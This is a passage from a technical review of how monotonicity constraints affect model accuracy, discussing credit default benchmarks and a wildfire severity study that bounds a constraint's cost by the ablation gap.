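Suppose the true default rates in two equally large groups are 10 and 12 percent, but the sample gives estimates of 13 and 9 percent. The total squared error is (13 − 10)² + (9 − 12)² = 18. If the lender knows only that the second rate can't be lower than the first, isotonic pooling replaces both estimates with their average, 11 percent. The error is then (11 − 10)² + (11 − 12)² = 2.

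This works for any true values in the right order. Call them a and b, with a ≤ b, and write the two estimates as m + h and m − h, where m is their average and h is half the gap between them. Pooling replaces both with m. Multiplying out the squares shows that the total squared error falls by

2h² + 2h(b − a).

The first term is positive and the second can't be negative, so pooling always reduces the total error. In the example, h and b − a are both 2, and the reduction is 8 + 8 = 16. One of the two estimates can still get worse. If the estimates were 13 and 12, pooling would move the second one to 12.5, further from its true value, but the total error would fall from 9 to 6.5.

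The formula also shows when a constraint does harm. Suppose the true rate is actually lower in the second group, by an amount t. Then b − a = −t, and the reduction becomes

2h² − 2ht = 2h(h − t).

This is negative, meaning that the error grows, only if t is larger than h. Since the estimates differ by 2h, pooling increases the error only when the true fall is more than half the estimated one. For example, with true rates of 12 and 8 and estimates of 13 and 9, pooling raises the error from 2 to 10. With the same estimates but true rates of 11 and 10, it lowers the error from 5 to 1, even though the constraint is wrong.

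With more data, the estimates get closer to the truth, so a correct constraint has fewer chance reversals to repair and its benefit shrinks towards zero. A wrong constraint does more harm, because a larger share of the reversals it removes are real. This fits the near-zero losses in accuracy on Koklev's two largest data sets and the prostate cancer study by Vallon and colleagues, in which constraints improved AUC only for samples of 100 and 200 patients.

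The benefit was extreme in the synthetic tests by Krasnov and colleagues, described earlier. With four inputs, the constraint cut the median squared error from 105 to 0.01, though largely because the unconstrained network was so unstable.

### Why was Polish Bankruptcy so expensive?

Koklev attributes the AUC loss on Polish Bankruptcy to too many constraints for a moderate amount of data, and suggests that the number of constrained inputs relative to the sample size may determine the loss. German Credit doesn't fit this explanation well. It has 4 constraints for 700 training records, or 5.7 per thousand, and Polish Bankruptcy has 41 for 7,352, or 5.6 per thousand. The ratios are almost the same, but the average AUC loss was 0.3 percent on German Credit and 2.4 percent on Polish Bankruptcy. The German estimate doesn't support the explanation, though it is too uncertain to refute it.

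The explanation is also odd in theory. A shortage of data is normally a reason to restrict a model, because there is more noise to guard against. If the constraints on Polish Bankruptcy were all correct, they should have helped more there than on Lending Club. A substantial loss of accuracy on a data set of this size suggests that some of the constraints contradict strong, real patterns.

Financial ratios can produce such patterns. One of Koklev's constraints requires that predicted risk never fall as the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity rises. A company with long-term liabilities of 20 and equity of 10 has a ratio of 2. If losses reduce its equity to −10, its debts exceed its assets, but the ratio drops to −2. The constraint prevents the model from treating the lower ratio as a warning. Other inputs, such as equity divided by total assets, still reveal the problem, so this one constraint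 may not matter much. But several of the 41 ratios could have similar flaws, and Koklev doesn't report how much each constraint reduced accuracy.

The enforcement algorithms may also have contributed to the loss. LightGBM's default method bounds predictions more tightly than necessary, and every split on one of the 41 constrained inputs can add another bound. LightGBM did lose the most AUC on these data, 2.9 percent. But CatBoost, which enforces constraints differently, still lost 2.0 percent, so LightGBM's bounds can't be the main reason.

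### Are constraints nearly free?

Koklev concludes that well-chosen constraints often reduce accuracy only slightly, especially for lenders with a lot of data. The results support this for the kind of constraint Koklev tested, but there are several reasons not to rely on the exact figures.

Koklev used only one split into training and test records for each data set, and lists this as a limitation. The bootstrap varies which test borrowers count but keeps the same two trained models, so its ranges leave out the variation that would come from training on different borrowers. On the Taiwan data, the constraints lowered AUC by similar amounts in all three libraries, between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three used the same split.

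Koklev checks the directions of constraints against the training data, which also tends to keep the loss of accuracy small because it selects rules that an unconstrained model would mostly follow anyway. This is sensible for a lender that wants accurate predictions. But Wang and Gupta wanted constraints partly for cases where the data support a pattern that people consider unfair. A developer who imposes a rule that contradicts the data should expect to lose more accuracy.

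Koklev also reports no violation rates, so we know how much the constraints reduced accuracy but not how many violations they removed. Plots of the unconstrained XGBoost models show some dips in the response to repayment status on the Taiwan data and to FICO score on Lending Club, so there were at least some violations to remove. But the 0.1 percent loss on Lending Club could mean either that the constraints removed many violations with little effect on accuracy, or that there were few violations to begin with.

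Five data sets are too few to tell which of their differences affect the loss in accuracy. The two that lost the least accuracy are the largest, but they also have the fewest inputs and at most six constraints. Polish Bankruptcy has the most constraints, the most inputs and the lowest default rate. The share of constrained inputs can't fully explain the differences in accuracy loss, because it is similar on Give Me Some Credit (60 percent) and Polish Bankruptcy (64 percent). Researchers could test the effect of size by training on random samples of 7,000 Lending Club loans with the same three constraints, and the effect of the number of constraints by adding the 41 Polish Bankruptcy constraints a few at a time.

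### Other estimates of the cost

The other study of Lending Club loans, described earlier, may imply a larger loss of accuracy. If the small loss that de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report is a fall in AUC from 0.70 to 0.69, it amounts to 1.4 percent, more than ten times Koklev's average for the same lender. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Koklev's models had only eight inputs, and *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* may have used more inputs and more constraints. The loss depends on the particular model and set of constraints, so a lender can't look up a figure for its type of loan.

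Researchers have disagreed for three decades about how constraints affect accuracy. Ben-David (1995), in *Monotonicity Maintenance in Information-Theoretic Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed choosing decision tree splits based on both error and monotonicity, which made the trees much less non-monotonic without lowering their accuracy. *Monotonicity Hints* (1996), an early paper on soft penalties, reported statistically significant improvements on a credit card task and a medical diagnosis task.

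Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009), in *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, were much more pessimistic. They compared eight classifiers on 15 real data sets. Five of the classifiers were ordinal, meaning they used the order of the classes, and some of those guaranteed monotone predictions. The classifiers with this guarantee had no meaningful advantage over a majority-based classifier, which in its simplest form always predicts the most common class.

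That would be a far worse result than any in Koklev's benchmark, but it doesn't measure the effect of monotonicity on accuracy, because the classifiers were different algorithms that also differed in other ways. Koklev compared two versions of the same algorithm, which isolates the effect of the constraint much better. The older study is a good reason to distrust particular monotone algorithms of its time, but it is only weak evidence that constrained boosted trees would lose much accuracy today.

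Tan (2026) found that the monotonicity constraint caused almost no loss of accuracy in tests on synthetic credit histories. Tan also calculated 95 percent ranges for the difference in AUC between the monotone network and unconstrained recurrent ones in ten comparisons. The least favorable end of any range put the monotone network only 0.0017 lower. The true risk in these data was monotone, so theory predicts little or no loss.

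In the same experiments, the choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the constraint did. Tan compared the monotone recurrent network with a monotone network that received only summaries of each history, such as the highest and the latest exposure. In data where recent exposures counted most, the network using summaries had an AUC up to 0.044 lower, or 0.034 lower with a more suitable type of neuron. A lender worried about losing a thousandth of AUC to a constraint could gain more by improving its inputs.

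Tan also objects to comparing constrained models with unconstrained ones. Many lenders already summarize each borrower's history in ways that can't fall when an exposure rises, then feed the summaries into boosted trees with constraints, so the whole system is monotone. For a lender that would never use an unconstrained model, the useful comparison is between two monotone models. Koklev's figures are most useful to a lender that is still choosing between constrained and unconstrained models.

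For that lender, the accuracy lost to constraints also depends on the unconstrained inputs. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) attributes much of the reported drop in accuracy to those inputs and to how researchers split the data. It also derives an upper bound on the drop from how much accuracy the model would lose without the constrained inputs.

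## Wildfire severity: why the measured cost depends on the other features

A model can satisfy any monotonicity constraint by ignoring the constrained inputs, so at worst a constraint makes those inputs useless. A developer can estimate the loss in that worst case by training a model without them. Boris Kriuk makes this argument in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* and tests it on wildfire records from Russia.

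### The bound and its proof

Take a family of models, such as boosted trees of a given size, and any performance measure for which higher is better. Write

- U for the best score that any model in the family can reach
- C for the best score among models that satisfy the constraint
- A for the best score among models that ignore the constrained features.

The cost of the constraint is U − C. The ablation gap, which is the performance lost by removing the constrained features, is U − A. The theorem is

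0 ≤ U − C ≤ U − A,

so a constraint can't cost more than the constrained features add to what the other features already provide. The proof takes three steps:

1. If a model ignores z, then f(x, z + d) = f(x, z) for every x, z and d. This satisfies the condition f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z), so every model that ignores the constrained features is also one of the models that satisfy the constraint.
2. Adding models to a set can't lower the best score in it, so A ≤ C ≤ U.
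3. Subtracting each of these from U gives the theorem.

The family must contain models that ignore the constrained features. Boosted trees meet this condition because a tree need not split on every input.

A two-point example shows that the accuracy lost to a constraint can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose a feature is 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half, and the outcome is always the reverse, 1 when the feature is 0 and 0 when it is 1. An unconstrained model can predict every case correctly. A model whose prediction must not fall as the feature rises can't predict 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so it gets at least half the cases wrong. A model without the feature must predict the same outcome for every case, so it also gets half of them wrong. Because the constraint is opposite to the pattern in the data, the accuracy lost to it equals the ablation gap, and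 both are 50 percentage points.

The proof does not depend on the direction of the constraint, so the bound holds even when the direction is wrong. It also holds for diminishing returns, convexity and single-peaked responses, since a flat line satisfies all of them. The bound covers soft penalties if they are zero for a flat response. The penalty in *DIM* compares the prediction's change with that of a linear baseline, so the bound would not cover it if the baseline rises.

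The theorem also does not cover strict monotonicity, which forbids flat stretches. In practice, this rule may add little error, because a model could satisfy it with a tiny slope. A rule that demands a minimum increase can raise error by far more than the ablation gap. For example, removing a feature that has no bearing on the outcome adds no error, but forcing the predicted risk up by ten points at every step of that feature would make the predictions far less accurate.

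Researchers often measure how much accuracy a model loses without certain features. Kriuk, who doesn't claim that the theorem is deep, argues that they should compare this loss with the accuracy lost by constraining those features.

### What the wildfire models had to predict

The data come from an earlier paper, *Advancing Eurasia Fire Understanding Through Machine Learning Techniques* (Kriuk, 2025), and cover 26,681 fires over 13 months, with the weather at each one. In the new experiment, the models classify each fire as a controlled burn (333 records), an uncontrolled burn (2,711) or a wildfire (23,637). Kriuk treats this as increasing order of severity, but the classes rank types of fire and don't measure how destructive each fire was.

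The labels may also contain mistakes. A random forest in the 2025 study failed to identify any uncontrolled burns, which Kriuk attributed partly to severe class imbalance. But uncontrolled burns are the second-largest class in the new experiment, at about a tenth of all records. Mislabeled classes would make it harder to tell which directions are physically right, though they would not affect the theorem.

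Kriuk imposed hard constraints on four weather inputs and left latitude and longitude free. The "textbook" directions are that severity must not fall as temperature or wind speed increases, and must not rise as humidity or precipitation increases. Even these directions are debatable for wildfire severity. In the 2025 analysis, wind stood out most for controlled and uncontrolled burns, the two lower severity classes.

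A second set of directions came from the data. For each training set, Kriuk trained an unconstrained model, checked whether its output rose or fell on average with each weather input, and then constrained the output to move in that direction. These screened directions matched all four textbook directions in 9 of 15 training sets. Of the seven directions that differed, six were for precipitation.

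The performance measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for one class combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores (*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, 2024). Suppose a model predicts "wildfire" for every fire. Its precision for wildfires is 0.886, their share of the records, and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.940. Its F1 for each of the other two classes is 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.313 even though it classifies 88.6 percent of the fires correctly.

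The table gives the results with screened directions. In the two rows without location, removing the weather inputs leaves no inputs, so the model predicts "wildfire" every time.

| Test data | Location included | Without constraints | With constraints | Without weather inputs | Cost | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | yes | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.7028 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
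| 2-degree blocks | yes | 0.6029 | 0.5850 | 0.5602 | 0.0179 | 0.0427 |
| Random splits | no | 0.7358 | 0.3888 | 0.3132 | 0.3470 | 0.4226 |
| 2-degree blocks | no | 0.5030 | 0.3713 | 0.3132 | 0.1317 | 0.1898 |

The cost is below the ablation gap in every row, but it varies almost twentyfold.

Controlled burns, the rarest class, have a large effect on these figures. With random splits and location included, the constraints lowered the F1 for controlled burns from 0.700 to 0.602, but the F1 for wildfires only from 0.979 to 0.974. About two-thirds of the 0.0473 loss therefore came from the 333 records of controlled burns, which make up 1.2 percent of the data. The same constraints would have lowered accuracy much less.

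### Why the choice of test data matters

With random splits, a test fire often has training fires close by. Kriuk's spatial blocks divided the map into squares of 2 degrees by 2 degrees and kept all the fires in a square together, so the models were tested on fires in squares they had not seen. The unconstrained model's macro-F1 fell from 0.8316 to 0.6029. Weather and location both became less useful, but the gain from adding weather to location shrank by two-thirds, from 0.1288 to 0.0427. By the theorem, no constraint on the weather inputs could then lower the score by more than 0.0427, at least for the best possible models.

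Larger blocks reduced the gap further, from 0.0942 with 1-degree blocks to 0.0184 with 5-degree blocks and 0.0050 with 10-degree blocks. The constrained model scored 0.0456 lower than the unconstrained one with the smallest blocks and 0.0139 higher with the largest. With 10-degree blocks, the weather inputs were contributing almost nothing for a constraint to take away, so that result on its own could mislead someone into thinking the physics had improved the model.

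The right test depends on what the model is for. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, explain that random splits usually overstate accuracy when the data are clustered, while spatial blocks often understate it unless the model has to predict for a new region. They cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variation explained ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test. They recommend test sets whose distance from the training data resembles that of the places where the model will be used. On this view, costs measured with nearby training fires matter more to a fire service that wants predictions for well-recorded districts, and the block results matter more to one expanding into unmapped territory.

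### How other features can make a constraint look cheap

Removing latitude and longitude raised the measured cost of the same weather constraints from 0.0473 to 0.3470 under random splits, because location can substitute for much of the weather data. A model with only the coordinates reached 84.5 percent of the full model's macro-F1 under random splits and 92.9 percent under 2-degree blocks. When a constraint prevents a model from using temperature as it otherwise would, the model can still learn from the coordinates which districts tend to have which kinds of fire.

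Kriuk calls this shielding. If some model that uses only the free features comes within 0.01 of the best possible score, the ablation gap is at most 0.01, and so is the loss in score from any constraint on the remaining features, even one in the wrong direction. For example, suppose a lender requires predicted default risk never to fall as income rises, which is backwards, but leaves monthly tax payments free. If each applicant's income can be estimated almost exactly from those payments, the model can use them in place of income, and accuracy will barely change. The lender may take this as evidence that the constraint is sensible.

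The same reasoning applies to the bladder cancer model. Abbas and colleagues note that after the constraints removed nearly all the influence of tumor stage and grade, the model recovered its performance from the unconstrained inputs, so its unchanged AUC is only weak evidence that the constrained directions were right.

Dividing the performance lost to a constraint by the ablation gap gives the share of the features' added value that the constraint removes. Under random splits, the weather constraints removed 37 percent of that value when location was included and 82 percent when it was not. A ratio near 100 percent, as in the two-point example, suggests that the constraint conflicts with the data. A low ratio is weak evidence in the constraint's favor, if the gap is large enough to measure.

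The 82 percent suggests that responses that only rise or only fall describe these fires badly. One possible reason, which Kriuk suggests in the 2025 study, is that people light controlled burns when temperature, wind and humidity are all moderate. A model would then have to identify a middle range of weather, which monotonicity constraints make difficult. Without location as a feature, the constrained model correctly identified no controlled burns under random splits, while the unconstrained model had an F1 of 0.597 for them.

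Another possible reason is that the constraint prevented a kind of memorization. Fires that are close together on the same day have nearly the same weather. With random splits, an unconstrained model can use temperature, humidity, wind and rain to match a test fire to a neighboring fire in the training data and predict the same class. Monotone trees are much worse at isolating such narrow combinations of values. If this happened, part of the 0.3470 cost comes from losing a shortcut that would not help in a new region. Without location, the cost was indeed lower under 2-degree blocks, at 0.1317, but still seven times the cost with location.

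### Many violations, little cost

The unconstrained model that included location broke the textbook directions in about 48 percent of tests, under both random splits and 2-degree blocks. Enforcing those directions reduced performance by 0.0501 under random splits and 0.0143 under blocks. A developer might conclude from the violation rate alone that the model had learned no physics, even though the drop in performance alone might suggest that it had already learned the physics.

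A model can violate a constraint on an irrelevant feature in every test, even though imposing the constraint wouldn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the severity of a fire depends only on how dry the vegetation is, but the model also has the last digit of the fire's record number. It gives dry sites a score of 0.7 and wet sites 0.3, subtracts 0.001 times the digit, and predicts a severe fire if the result is above 0.5. If the constraint is that the score must never fall as the digit rises, the violation rate is 100 percent, because raising the digit always lowers the score. But the digit never moves a score across 0.5, so a model without it makes the same predictions. The ablation gap is therefore zero, and the constraint can be imposed without reducing accuracy.

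Real features are rarely this irrelevant, but they can be nearly redundant. If location already provides most of the information in the weather, the model's remaining response to temperature is small, and chance can determine its direction because that direction has little effect on accuracy. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues more broadly that when many different models fit a data set almost equally well, some of them may well be monotone. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) proposes collecting such models so that users can choose one that meets their constraints. Training only for accuracy does not favor the monotone models in this collection.

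If the best unconstrained model has no violations, it already satisfies the constraint, so enforcing the constraint has no cost. Kriuk describes violation rate and cost as logically independent, which is too strong in this respect. Kriuk's example of a zero violation rate with a positive cost uses two different constraints. The model never violates an increasing constraint, and the cost is that of imposing a decreasing one. For a single constraint, a high violation rate can still go with any cost from zero up to the ablation gap.

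The 48 percent also comes from very small steps. Kriuk compared the scores 5 percent of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) above and below each observed value, and left out pairs whose scores hardly differed. Over such small steps, trees mostly respond to noise, and noise would produce a rate near 50 percent. The broader trends were more sensible. On average, the unconstrained model's output rose with temperature and fell with humidity in all 15 training sets, although 43 percent of the temperature tests and 49 percent of the humidity tests under 2-degree blocks were violations.

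### How a forbidden effect can return through a free feature

Location makes a weather constraint cheap, but it doesn't undo it, because a hotter day does not change a fire's latitude. A free feature that changes along with a constrained one can undo it, like the past-year count of late payments in the earlier lending example. The risk is greatest when the developer calculates the free feature from the constrained one. Suppose the predicted severity must not fall as temperature rises, and the developer adds a free "heat index" that goes up by one point with every degree. The model might compute

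score = 2 × temperature − 3 × heat index.

An extra degree raises the score by 2 if the index is held fixed, so the model satisfies the constraint. But when a day is actually one degree hotter, the index also rises by one, so the score falls by 1.

The simplest remedy is to leave such features out, as Abbas and colleagues did with scores that re-encoded tumor stage. If a calculated feature is too useful to drop, the developer can constrain it too, provided it always rises or always falls as the original feature rises. In the example, requiring the score not to fall as the index rises would rule out the −3. Either way, a direction test should change the original measurement and recalculate everything that depends on it.

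Kriuk would add the amount of sunlight as a free feature only if a formula based on the four weather inputs explained no more than 90 percent of its variation. The formula explained 26 percent, so Kriuk admitted the feature but gave the model only what remained after subtracting the formula's prediction.

This subtraction can cause leakage. If the temperature rises while the measured sunlight stays the same, the formula's prediction changes, and so does the leftover. Kriuk reports that a test of the whole system, including this step, found no violations of the constrained directions. Finding none is surprising, because the model with an unconstrained leftover could respond to it in either direction. The test may have held the leftover fixed, in which case it would have missed any violations caused by changes in the leftover.

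### A check before training and a noise floor

Because the ablation gap limits the cost, a researcher can find out whether an experiment is worth running before training any constrained model. Kriuk proposes this procedure:

1. Train an unconstrained model with all the features, and another without the features to be constrained.
2. Subtract the second score from the first to get the ablation gap.
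3. If the gap is smaller than the experiment's noise floor, stop, because the experiment can't measure the cost of any constraint on those features.
4. Otherwise, train the constrained model. If it scores below the model without the features by more than the noise floor, look for a fault in the training.

Kriuk estimated the noise floor from pairs of models whose order is fixed by theory. For example, a constrained model should never do worse than one that ignores the constrained features, or better than the same model without constraints. Of 318 such comparisons, 18 came out in the wrong order. In the largest reversal, a model with the sunlight feature constrained to lower severity scored 0.0220 lower in macro-F1 than a model without that feature, although it could have matched that model by ignoring sunlight. Kriuk takes 0.0220 as the smallest difference that the experiment can resolve.

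By this standard, the cost of 0.0179 under 2-degree blocks is too small to interpret. An ordinary bootstrap gives a 95 percent range of about 0.025 on either side of that estimate, which includes zero. The 5-degree and 10-degree blocks fail the check before any constrained training, because their ablation gaps are only 0.0184 and 0.0050. The costs of 0.0473 and 0.3470 under random splits are well above the floor.

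The reversals occur because the theorem compares the best possible models, while an experiment compares the models that training produced. With 5-degree blocks, the constrained model scored 0.5625 and the location-only model scored 0.5670, so the measured cost of 0.0229 exceeded the measured gap of 0.0184. The theorem shows that this can't happen with the best possible models. Greedy tree-building algorithms don't search for the option of ignoring the weather, and Auguste and colleagues showed that their rules for enforcing constraints can also be stricter than necessary. Using fewer features can also improve predictions on new data by reducing overfitting, so some of the reversals may be real differences and not noise.

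The floor of 0.0220 applies only to this experiment. Kriuk used one data set and one random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, and expects that more seeds would raise the floor. The floor may also be stricter than necessary for tests with random splits, where no reversal exceeded 0.0080. The 0.0220 came from spatial blocks, where scores also varied much more between test sets.

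### What the bound implies for the credit models

Koklev did not report ablation gaps, but they can be roughly inferred from the results with reversed constraints. The bound also applies to constraints in the wrong direction, so the loss from reversing them can't exceed the loss from removing the constrained inputs, as long as the fitted models are close to the best possible ones. On Give Me Some Credit, reversing the constraints lowered AUC by 21.2 percent, so removing those six inputs would probably lower it by at least about that much. The correct constraints lowered AUC by 0.2 percent, roughly a hundredth of the inferred loss from removing the inputs. Proxies among the other inputs can't explain such a small loss, because they would also have kept the loss from the reversed constraints small.

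This inference supports the constraints much less on Polish Bankruptcy. Reversing them reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as imposing them in the intended directions. This shows only that the intended constraints removed at most about 60 percent of the value the inputs added. On German Credit, even the loss from the reversed constraints could be due to chance, and the ablation gap might be close to zero. If it is, the small loss from the intended constraints is no evidence that their directions are right.
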